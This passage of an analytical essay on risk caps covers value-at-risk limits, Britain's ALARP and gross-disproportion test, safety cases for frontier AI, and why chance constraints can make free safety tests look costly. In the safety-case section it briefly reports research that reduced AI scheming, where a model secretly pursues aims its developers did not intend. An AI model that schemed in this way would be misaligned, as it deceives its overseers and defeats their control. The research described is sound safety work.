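| Value-at-risk limit | $102.4 | $90.0 | $49.5 |
| Limit of 40 cents on expected loss | $102.0 | $90.0 | $70.0 |

Raising wealth to the floor in a slump costs 90 cents and cuts the probability of falling below the floor by nine percentage points. Doing the same in a crash costs 80 cents and cuts it by only one point. The investor therefore insures against the slump but not the crash, which uses up the 1% allowance exactly. The investor pays for part of this insurance by holding fewer claims that pay out in a crash, and so is slightly poorer in a crash than with no limit.

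Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern is general. Whenever the limit affects the investor's plan, the investor insures against moderately bad states and leaves the worst states, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. Which states go uninsured does not depend on the investor's wealth or preferences. In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculate, with a floor at 90% of initial wealth and periods of three months to a year, losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% larger than without the limit. The increase is modest, but regulators impose such limits to prevent these losses.

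If markets fall so far before the end of the period that wealth could finish on either side of the floor, the investor puts more into shares than an unrestricted investor would, in the hope of a recovery. Basak and Shapiro show that, in a market where some investors face the limit, this demand makes share prices more volatile in a downturn. They suggest that it might help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they did not test their model against those firms' records.

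Basak and Shapiro's alternative is to limit the expected loss below the floor, measured at market prices. In the last row of the table, this limit is 40 cents. The investor meets it by insuring fully against the slump and partly against the crash, which raises wealth in a crash to $70. In many of the realistic cases they examine, losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under the expected-loss limit. The gap depends heavily on how tight the expected-loss limit is and how cautious the investor is. For a fairly cautious investor over three months, it nearly disappears.

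A limit on expected loss does not prevent risk-filling. The investor in the last row uses the whole 40 cents, as the other investor used the whole 1%. For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, limiting the expected loss is equivalent to capping the probability.

When catastrophes differ in size, however, an operator may neglect the worst ones, just as the investor neglects the worst states. Suppose that a regulator caps the overall probability of an accident that kills at least a hundred people at 0.10%, and that a plant has a 0.10% risk of an accident that kills 200 people and a separate 0.10% risk of one that kills a million. The operator can eliminate the first risk for 2 units or the second for 10. Either step meets the cap, so the operator eliminates the smaller accident because that is cheaper.

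### What later models changed

Basak and Shapiro apply the limit once, to the investor's final wealth. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, point out that firms re-evaluate the limit as trading goes on. In their model, a trader whose limit is continually updated always takes less risk than an unrestricted trader, and extreme losses become less likely.

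The reason is easiest to see in a simpler version, where a risk manager repeatedly estimates the possible loss over the next short period, assuming the trader's holdings stay the same. That loss grows with the amount invested, so a limit on it usually works as a ceiling on the position. The trader can no longer meet the limit today with a plan that takes large risks later.

Both models assume that each further dollar of loss bothers a trader more than the last. But many traders share in profits through bonuses and can walk away from a ruined firm. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) considers traders who care less about each further dollar of loss. It argues that neither value-at-risk nor expected shortfall, another name for conditional value-at-risk, restrains these traders, because they can satisfy any such limit with contracts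 that usually pay a little but very rarely lose an enormous amount. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) adds that the idealized market in the original proof does not fully explain the failure.

*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) finds that repeated checks also help with these traders, but only if the continually applied limit is strict enough relative to the asset's expected return per unit of risk. If that return is too high, even a bad result at the chosen probability is still a profit, and the limit does not cap how much a trader may buy. The paper also argues that access to derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, makes the limit ineffective again, because the trader can keep renewing the rare-disaster contracts and pass every check.

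The limit that worked in Armstrong and Brigo's model used a second utility function, chosen by the risk manager, that counts each further dollar of loss more heavily than the last. Unlike a limit on probability alone, such a limit takes into account how bad an outcome is.

### The British regulator's three regions

British safety law deals with risk-filling by requiring people to keep reducing risk below the limit. The duty is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, combines it with a cap. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions, with these guideline figures for one person's annual risk of death:

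| Region | Annual risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if its risks are ALARP and its operator reviews them periodically |
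| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

HSE has a separate criterion for large industrial accidents. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

HSE says it combines a limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits because each is flawed on its own. Regulators who rely only on limits often have to assume the worst case, and can end up demanding benefits at disproportionate cost. Comparing costs with benefits alone sets no upper bound on risk, although HSE believes society regards some risks as unacceptable. A third approach, requiring the best available technology everywhere, would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

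The ALARP duty must be combined with the limit because a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be high. If no safeguards for Full existed and its benefit were so large that giving it up counted as a disproportionate sacrifice, its 0.30% risk of catastrophe would be ALARP, but the limit would still exclude it.

Actual risks in Britain were far below the limits when HSE published these figures. In 1999–2000, the annual risk of death at work was about one in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related industries, a thirteenth of the limit for workers. The public's annual risk of death from using gas was about one in 1.5 million. This is some evidence that people do not always fill an allowance, but it does not show that ALARP is the reason. HSE notes that the limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and that most industries do much better. These figures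 are also averages, so some individuals may have faced much higher risks.

### The gross-disproportion test

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Under that ruling, an employer weighs a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, whereas spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

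The test therefore starts from a presumption in favour of the measure, and a measure can be compulsory even when it costs more than it saves. Applied to an all-or-nothing catastrophe, it becomes: adopt a measure unless

c > g × L × Δp,

where c is the cost of the measure, Δp is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, L is the catastrophe loss and g is the disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view for operators of British pipelines, expresses the same idea as a ratio. A measure is not worth taking if its costs divided by its benefits exceed the disproportion factor.

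The courts have not said how large g should be, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors used, as a starting point, a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These figures come from HSE's evidence at a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

Suppose the developer could monitor a Staged release for early signs of trouble. Monitoring costs 8 and cuts the risk from 0.09% to 0.04%, so with L at 10,000 it reduces the expected loss by 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5.

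| Rule | Comparison | Should the developer monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.10% | The risk of 0.09% is already under the cap | No |
| Expected value | A cost of 8 against a saving of 5 | No |
| ALARP with g = 3 | A cost of 8 against 3 × 5 = 15 | Yes |
| Lexical priority | Any cost against any reduction in risk | Yes |

Monitoring leaves the developer with a benefit of 62 and a risk of 0.04%. ALARP would also require the better safeguards on Full, since they reduce the benefit by only 0.5, far below the limit of 3 × 10,000 × 0.0008 = 24. But it would not require the developer to switch from Staged to Limited, because that would reduce the benefit by 30 to lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points, and the limit for that reduction is 3 × 4 = 12.

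With a constant factor, ALARP is the same as expected value with a larger catastrophe loss, here 3L = 30,000. A developer who must meet both the cap and ALARP therefore maximizes b − 3pL below the cap. This is the variant of the chance constraint that maximizes b − pL below the cap, with the loss tripled.

But HSE's factor rises with the size of the risk, which makes the cap less abrupt. Suppose the developer uses a factor of 2 for small risks and 10 for risks close to the cap. Each unit of probability then carries a penalty of 20,000 at the bottom of the range and 100,000 near the cap, and above the cap no benefit is enough to justify the risk. Under a plain cap, the penalty jumps from zero to infinity.

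The result can also depend on how the developer groups its measures. Suppose the monitoring consists of alarms that cost 1 and remove 0.04 percentage points of risk, and night staff who cost 7 and remove the last 0.01. Together they pass the test, but judged separately only the alarms do, because the night staff cost 7 and the limit for the risk they remove is 3. Judging measures separately is more sensible, because otherwise a developer could be made to buy a nearly useless measure just because it was grouped with a good one. HSE similarly warns its inspectors against demanding every conceivable barrier, and says they can require a barrier only if its own cost is not grossly disproportionate.

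### The return of the price

The cap let the developer choose Staged over Full without agreeing on L, but under ALARP it cannot decide on monitoring without L. With g at 3, monitoring is compulsory if L is above about 5,300, whereas under expected value it is worthwhile only above 16,000. HSE could put a monetary value on safety measures because it had a benchmark of about £1 million for preventing one death, taken from the appraisal of road schemes, and it used higher values for risks that people especially fear. There is no comparable benchmark for human extinction.

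This objection is serious for measures near the borderline but weak for those that sacrifice little. The better safeguards on Full are required at any L above about 210, which is roughly twice the benefit of the release. People who think a catastrophe is worse than that can agree to adopt the safeguards without agreeing on a value for L.

In practice, British inspectors rarely do calculations. In the great majority of cases, HSE compares an employer's precautions with recognized good practice, which regulators, employers, unions and others have agreed on in advance. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP, or as a reason to fall below existing standards.

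The factor g is also in dispute. The interim report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent review for the British government, described a culture of risk aversion and disagreement about the meaning of "reasonably practicable". The final report recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) connects this recommendation with a 2011 case in which a UK Supreme Court judge called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Nail's law firm had proposed essentially the same change to the taskforce. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs should not exceed benefits, g would fall to 1 and the developer would no longer have to monitor Staged.

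The government has been more cautious. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, after a consultation planned for summer 2026. It complains that regulators have pushed for reductions in risk with no health benefit, partly through a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government's complaint is about the opposite of risk-filling, which leaves risk in place even when reducing it would be cheap. HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three regions.

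### ALARP for AI developers

Some safety engineers want AI developers to adopt the same discipline. Their proposals concern safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, call for a proportionate approach to reducing AI risks, agreed through discussion with the people affected. Under their approach, developers would weigh safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy, so c in the formula would include losses that are hard to express in money.

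In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply ALARP to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They object that most AI safety cases start from a finished model and infer that it is safe because testing has not revealed a problem. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with testing as only one step.

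They propose that developers first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally record the remaining risk. For instance, a developer may be unable to remove everything about weapons from a model's training data. It could then use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests and, because that training is imperfect, also teach the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The organization responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. Under ALARP, it may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

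This would address risk-filling, because a developer that had met a limit would still have to explain why it rejected the next safeguard. However, the formula is difficult to apply. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Such a result shows that a measure helps, but not how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe, which is the Δp that the formula requires. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods used in other industries to be difficult to apply to frontier AI.

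Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could produce one convincing argument and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout a system's life. They think the critics have described a well-known misuse of safety cases that safety engineers call paper safety.

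That reply defends the ideal better than the practice. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence on whether safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which highlighted how a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise.

Competition makes it hard to define which costs the test should count. Suppose that monitoring also delays the developer's release, and that a rival takes sales worth 10 as a result. The developer's total cost is then 18, which exceeds 15, so it can claim that monitoring is grossly disproportionate. But the rival gains those sales and customers still get a product, so the cost to society is much closer to 8. If every developer had to monitor, none would lose sales to a less careful competitor, and each would find monitoring reasonably practicable. The developer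 might reply, perhaps correctly, that its delay sends customers to a more dangerous product, but every developer in a race can make that argument.

British employers face competition too, but recognized good practice gives them a common standard. HSE tells its inspectors that a strict precaution does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. HSE must first evaluate it and recognize it as good practice. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI does not yet have standards from which developers could derive such requirements. Until it does, a developer that adopts a safeguard does not oblige its rivals to do the same.

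## When new information arrives, and plans made in stages

A safety test can change an estimate of risk without changing the technology. Under a cap on risk, the new estimate may rule out an option that the old one allowed. By the rule's own standard, the developer may then be better off not running the test. For the same reason, the rule can lead a developer to abandon its plan halfway through.

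### A free test that costs 7 units

Suppose the developer must choose between Hold and a release with a benefit of 70. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case a release carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the risk is 0.03%. The overall risk of a release is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.03% = 0.077%. This is under the 0.10% cap, so the developer releases.

Now suppose that a free test always shows correctly whether the system is dangerous. If the developer applies the cap after seeing the result, it must hold back a dangerous system, so it releases only nine times in ten and its expected benefit falls to 63. The overall risk also falls, to 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 0.01%, or about 0.028%, but a plain chance constraint assigns no value to lowering a risk that was already under the cap. The test therefore has a value of −7, and the developer would give up as much as 7 units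 of expected benefit to avoid it.

The developer could instead apply the cap once, before the test, to its whole plan. Testing the system and releasing it whatever the result carries the same 0.077% risk as releasing it untested. This plan meets the cap, so testing leaves the developer no worse off. But one time in ten, the developer releases a system just after learning that its risk is five times the cap.

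| Plan | Expected benefit | Overall risk | Highest risk the developer may knowingly take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 70 | 0.077% | 0.077% |
| Test, then release whatever the result | 70 | 0.077% | 0.5% |
| Test, then release unless dangerous | 63 | 0.028% | 0.03% |
| Hold | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If the developer holds the release after a bad result, free information has negative value. If it releases, it carries out an option it would have rejected had it known the result from the start. If it plans to release but changes its mind when the bad result arrives, it is time-inconsistent, because the plan that was best at the start is no longer best after that result.

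### Good's theorem

Someone who maximizes expected value never has this problem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such a person does at least as well on average by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let e stand for the possible results of a test and a for the available options. Without the test, a person must choose one option to cover every result, and the best they can do is

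maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × E[value of a given e].

With the test, they can choose the best option for each result, which gives

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[value of a given e].

The second sum can't be smaller than the first, because the person could still choose the same option after every result. It is larger if some result would lead them to choose something better.

The theorem assumes that the person updates probabilities in the standard way and that looking at the evidence doesn't change the outcomes. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to uncertain evidence. The guarantee holds only on average, so a test can still mislead someone on a particular occasion. Someone who trusts a faulty sensor too much may also do worse with it than without it.

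Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, put the proof in terms of plans. With two options and two possible results there are four plans, such as "release unless dangerous". Two of these ignore the result, and only those two are available without the test, so testing adds plans and takes none away. A cap that applies after the result breaks this argument, because a bad result removes the best plan, which was to release regardless. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), being free to ignore the evidence matters in a similar way when probabilities are imprecise.

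In the release example, the test lowers benefit by 7 units and risk by 0.049 percentage points. For an expected-value maximizer who would hold back a dangerous system, the test is worth 0.00049 × L − 7, or 17.5 when L is 50,000. If L is below about 14,300, the developer would release even a dangerous system, so the test is worth nothing but does no harm.

Lexical priority also never makes free information harmful. The proof works for lists of numbers as well as for single numbers, because choosing the better list after each result also gives the better average list. This follows from independence, which lexical priority satisfies. With the original figures, the lexical developer holds the system back whatever the test shows, so the test is worthless to it. If holding instead carried a risk of 0.08%, the developer would release an untested system, which has a risk of 0.077%. With the test,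 it would hold back a dangerous system and release any other, which would cut the overall risk to 0.035% and the benefit to 63. The same loss of 7 units made a capped developer avoid the test, but the lexical developer welcomes the test because it counts the fall in risk as a gain.

### Independence and the wish not to know

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed the converse, that anyone who violates independence will sometimes turn down free information.

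The developer's earlier violation of independence illustrates the argument. The developer preferred Staged when a release was certain to be allowed, but when a random draw gave it a one-in-four chance of being allowed to release, it preferred to commit to Full, for an expected benefit of 25. Suppose somebody offers to reveal the result of the draw before the developer commits. The developer can foresee that it would then choose Staged whenever a release was allowed, for an expected benefit of 17.5. It therefore declines the offer, and would give up as much as 7.5 units of expected benefit to avoid learning the result, even though the result contains no information about how dangerous either release is.

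Wakker says he assumes only that people can foresee their later choices and have no way to bind themselves. If he assumed that people stick to their plans, his argument would be circular, because time consistency is more or less equivalent to independence, which he sets out to prove. A developer that could bind itself to Full could safely hear the result.

He must also assume that information changes nothing else, such as what a person wants or how hard the decision is to analyse. He concedes that this may look circular too, since one could explain away any violation of independence as a breach of these conditions. He suggests that readers may prefer to treat the argument as a proposal for how to set up decision theory.

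Someone who defends violations of independence can accept Wakker's result and conclude that avoiding information is sometimes reasonable. This may be right for a person who values a sure gain and would rather not hear news that spoils it. But this argument is a poor defence of a cap on the probability of catastrophe, because the developer would be choosing not to learn about a risk that other people bear.

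### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers came across the problem when they calculated the value of information in chance-constrained programs. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from imperfect evidence. Normally 0 ≤ EVSI ≤ EVPI. R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gave an example of a chance-constrained program where 0 > EVSI > EVPI, meaning that imperfect evidence made the average result worse and perfect information made it worse still.

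The release example gives the same ordering. Suppose a weaker test catches half of all dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. It raises an alarm 5% of the time, and the developer then does not release the system. In the other 95% of cases, the estimated risk falls to about 0.055% and the developer releases it. The expected benefit is 66.5 units, so the weaker test lowers the expected benefit by 3.5 units, compared with 7 for the perfect test.

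Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They treated the dilemma as one Blau only believed he had found, and complained that he then hinted at philosophical objections about rival schools of statistics without developing them.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson extended the criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) by comparing the method with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner puts a cost on repairing a shortfall after it happens, such as the price of emergency oil. Their argument relied on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence. In the earlier release to n thousand users, for example, the cap and an L of 50,000 gave the same answer only until the benefits doubled. They also surveyed applications and found little evidence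 that people used chance-constrained programming with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper argued in their 1983 *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* that the critics had made errors in analysing a simple, artificial example.

The later debate was about how to formulate the problem. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considers a planner who knows the form of a probability distribution but not its parameters, and who can draw a sample before deciding. It derives the value of the sample for recourse models and, using a utility function, obtains similar results for chance-constrained ones. In this formulation, the expected value of the information is not negative.

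LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) objected that introducing the utility function had produced a different problem, so the fact that information behaved well in the new problem did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) attributed to LaValle the claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of the probabilities, and offered a counterexample to show that this claim rested on a misstated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained program.

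LaValle seems right on the main point. By Good's theorem, a person who maximizes expected utility never gives free information a negative value. So if a capped problem produces Blau's ordering, no expected-utility problem can be equivalent to it, which fits Arzac's earlier result about fixed caps. Jagannathan's version may still be the better problem to solve, but that is a reason to replace the cap. The errors that Charnes and Cooper alleged in particular examples would not settle the matter either, because the release example produces the effect in a few lines of arithmetic.

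The effect depends on when the cap applies. If the cap covers the whole plan, which is made before the evidence arrives, the value of information cannot be negative. The developer who chooses this version has to accept the 0.5% release.

### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv raised the problem of time consistency in 1996 with a constrained Markov decision process, which limits expected cost. Without such a limit, the best plan from the start is also the best plan from every state it reaches, which is known as Bellman's principle. Haviv's example shows that this principle can fail when there is a limit.

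Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe the example in detail. The agent must spend no more than an expected 0.125 of its time in bad states. Half the time, chance sends it to a region where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, whatever it does. The other half of the time it arrives at a state called y, where it has two actions:

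- Action a earns $10 a step and leads to few enough bad states to keep the whole plan within the limit.
- Action b earns $20 a step and leads to bad states 0.1 of the time.

A plan that uses b has an expected frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit of 0.125, so the agent must plan to take a. But an agent that started at y would take b, because 0.1 is under the limit and b yields twice as much.

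Chong and colleagues answer that the agent at y faces a different problem, because the chance of landing in the bad region has already used up some of the limit. The limit left for y is r, where 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × r = 0.125, so r = 0.05. Only action a meets this limit, so the original plan is still best at y. They prove more generally that an optimal plan remains optimal at every later state if the limit there is adjusted for the risk used elsewhere in the plan. The Lagrangian multiplier on the limit stays the same throughout.

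This preserves a form of Bellman's principle, but Chong and colleagues suspect it would not satisfy Haviv. They cite a definition of time consistency by the operations researcher Alexander Shapiro, which requires that the best decision in any state not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot happen. An agent at y knows it will never enter the bad region, yet that region is the only reason it cannot take b.

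A residual limit can also become so loose that it rules nothing out. In another of their examples, a person wants to spend no more than an expected 0.3 of the time before retirement without money. They have a tiny chance, ε, of winning the lottery. If they lose, they can buy a yacht or not. The yacht would leave them broke 0.4 of the time, so they don't buy it and are broke 0.2 of the time. If they win, they can save the money or squander it. The residual limit for a winner is 0.2 + 0.1/ε. With a one-in-100 chance of winning, this is more than 10, so a winner could be broke all the time without exceeding it. Whenever ε is below one in 11, the best plan is for the winner to squander everything, because winning is so unlikely that what happens afterwards hardly affects the average.

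A developer with a cap on its whole plan can reason in the same way about bad news. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the test will reveal a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that otherwise the risk is 0.03%. A plan to release regardless of the result has an overall risk of about 0.08%, so the cap allows it, even though the developer would still release after learning that the risk was 50%.

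Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to every possible path instead of the average. This would stop a lottery winner from squandering the money, though a winner who could afford a yacht might still buy one. But Haviv's original example would have no permissible plan, because half of the paths lead to the region with a frequency of 0.2.

Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should apply only to what the decision-maker controls. At y, the agent cannot influence the bad region, so the limit should cover only the consequences of a and b. The agent can then take b, which is the best choice whether it plans from the start or from y. This works well for an outside danger, such as the one that pushed every release option over the cap in an earlier example. It works less well for risks that the developer took earlier, because a developer that ignored every risk it could no longer change could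 use up its full cap again with each new decision.

### Two kinds of residual budget

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that has to cross a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is never rocky. The expected cost must not exceed 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of entering it rises to 8. Under the best plan that meets the limit, the rover enters anyway, because the expected cost is only 2 when the sensor indicates no rocks, and the two cases average 5.

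Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. In their simplified version of the problem, the agent knowingly exceeds its limit in half of runs, even though a lower-cost action is available. Re-planning at each step doesn't repair the original plan. An agent that starts on the supposedly best plan and then re-plans earns less reward than one that starts with the other action.

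Their solution is to apply the limit at every point. Whatever the agent has observed, the cost so far plus the expected future cost must never exceed the original limit. Ho and colleagues prove that the best plan then satisfies Bellman's principle and, if any plan meets the limits, never needs to randomize. Under this rule, the rover takes tunnel B after a bad reading.

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) study stochastic control, the mathematics of steering a system subject to random shocks. Their paper, *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, shows that adding a limit on a probability at the final date makes an otherwise consistent series of problems inconsistent if decisions depend only on the system's current state. The limit concerns all the states the system could have reached, so knowing the actual one is not enough. Consistency returns if the planner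 tracks the whole probability distribution, but this is usually too much to compute.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, found a simpler way, which they illustrate with the management of a dam. The planner tracks the level of the constraint from stage to stage as an extra quantity. This level can rise after some events and fall after others, as long as the changes average zero. In the release example, the developer starts with a budget of 0.10%. It could plan to have 0.03% if the test shows no danger and 0.73% if it does, since 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 0.73% = 0.10%. A dangerous system, at 0.5%, is then within its budget.

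The budget of Carpentier and colleagues can therefore grow sevenfold after bad news. This makes the developer's original plan consistent and removes its reason to avoid the test, but the extra allowance comes entirely from a safe result that did not occur. Under the method of Ho and colleagues, the test causes no risk, so the allowance stays at 0.10% and the developer holds back the dangerous system. This seems much closer to what people want from a safety limit. However, the developer still prefers not to test, because an untested release, with a risk of 0.077%, also meets the limit. Similarly, a rover that could switch off its sensor would have an expected cost of 5 in tunnel A and could go in.

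Consistency also requires a rule that counts every improvement. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) gives an example in which a planner must buy between one and two units of something whose price will be either 1 or 4, and wants to minimize the worst-case cost. The lowest possible worst-case cost is 4, from buying one unit at the high price. Buying two units at the low price costs only 2, so a plan that does this is among the best at the outset. Once the price turns out to be low, that plan is no longer best, because buying one unit costs 1. A chance constraint similarly ignores differences between risks below the cap, but a developer who maximizes b − pL under the cap avoids that part of the problem.

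### The incentive to avoid evaluations

Regulators often apply a cap to someone else's estimate of risk, which gives that person a reason not to improve it. Pozzi and colleagues model the manager of an ageing structure who must repair it if the probability of failure is above 10%. A failure would cost the manager three times as much as a repair, so without the rule the manager would repair only when the probability was above one in three. The regulator also counts the harm to the public, and puts the cost of a failure at ten times that of a repair.

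If the probability is just under 10%, the manager would pay up to 14% of the cost of a repair to avoid a free inspection, because it might lead to a compulsory repair that the manager doesn't think is worthwhile. If the probability is just over 10%, the manager would pay up to 56% of the repair cost for the inspection, because it might remove the obligation to repair.

Evidence that barely changes the manager's estimate can also be worth a great deal. At a probability of 10%, leaving the structure alone costs the manager an expected 0.3 repairs, and repairing it costs 1. Evidence that is equally likely to move the estimate just above or just below 10% therefore changes the manager's expected cost by half the difference, or 0.35 repairs.

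The developer has similar incentives. Suppose that the estimated risk of Staged is 0.099% and that a minor study would move it to either 0.097% or 0.101%, with equal probability. After the second result, the developer would have to go back to Limited and would lose 30 units, so the study lowers its expected value by 15 units. If the estimate is instead 0.101% and the study would move it to 0.099% or 0.103%, again with equal probability, the study raises the developer's expected value by 15 units.

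A developer could therefore keep commissioning small studies while its estimate is above the cap and stop as soon as it falls below. Suppose a system's risk is 0.5% if it is dangerous and 0.03% if it is not, and the current estimate is 0.101%. If each study moves the estimate only slightly, the developer will get it down to the 0.10% cap about 99.75% of the time before the evidence proves the system dangerous. The developer can do this honestly, because a 99.75% chance of 0.10% and a 0.25% chance of 0.5% average to 0.101%, as unbiased estimates must.

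Pozzi and colleagues point out that the law can have the same effect. It generally treats recklessness (knowingly exposing others to a risk) more severely than negligence (failing to take reasonable care), so a person who suspects a problem may prefer not to confirm it. They also cite Steve Rayner's account of an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

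### Compulsory tests and prices

The most direct remedy is to make testing compulsory. Pozzi and colleagues note that building codes already require some data collection. In the release example, a compulsory test cuts the overall risk from 0.077% to 0.028% but lowers the benefit by 7 units. Someone who puts L above 14,300 should think this worthwhile.

The requirement also has to specify how good the test must be. Given the choice, a developer would prefer the test that catches only half of dangerous systems, since it costs 3.5 units instead of 7. Pozzi and colleagues consider a broader rule that would require people to buy any information whose value to society, calculated by a set formula, exceeds its cost, but they expect it to be controversial. Nobody can list in advance every test worth running on a new technology, so the developer will usually keep some choice about how thoroughly to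 test.

A price on risk changes the developer's incentives. In the structural example, Pozzi and colleagues calculate a penalty for failure equal to the cost of about four repairs, and a subsidy of 30% of the cost of each repair. A failure then costs the manager about 7 times the full price of a repair, and a repair costs 0.7 times that price, so the manager wants to repair whenever the probability of failure is above 10%. This makes the limit redundant and removes the manager's reason to avoid inspections. They choose these figures so that the penalties pay for the subsidies, but that balance depends on assumptions about how many structures need repair.

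A regulator can't collect a penalty after human extinction, and perhaps not after a smaller catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. But Pozzi and colleagues note that the regulator could charge the penalty in advance, in proportion to the estimated probability of failure. A proportional charge doesn't discourage testing. A test may raise or lower the estimate, but the average charge stays the same if the developer doesn't change its plans, and falls if the result leads it to choose a safer option. Setting the price, however, requires agreeing on something like L.

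Keeping the cap and adding a penalty p on L helps if p is high enough. The table shows the value of the perfect test to a developer who maximizes b − pL and must also meet the cap after seeing the result.

| Price on catastrophe (L) | Value of the test at a benefit of 70 | Value of the test at a benefit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cap) | −7 | −100 |
| 10,000 | −2.1 | −95.1 |
| 30,000 | 7.7 | −85.3 |

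At a benefit of 70 and a price of 30,000, the developer would hold back a dangerous system even without the cap, so it wants to know whether the system is dangerous. At a benefit of 1,000, only the cap would stop the release of a dangerous system, so the developer again avoids the test. The cap's main advantage over a price is that it still binds when the benefit is very large, but that is also when a developer has the most to lose from learning that its system is dangerous.

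## When the probability of catastrophe is itself uncertain

So far the developer has had one probability of catastrophe to compare with the cap. In practice, two competent analysts can study the same release and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 25. Anyone who sets a cap must also state which estimate has to meet it, and this choice can matter as much as the level of the cap.

### Three readings of a cap

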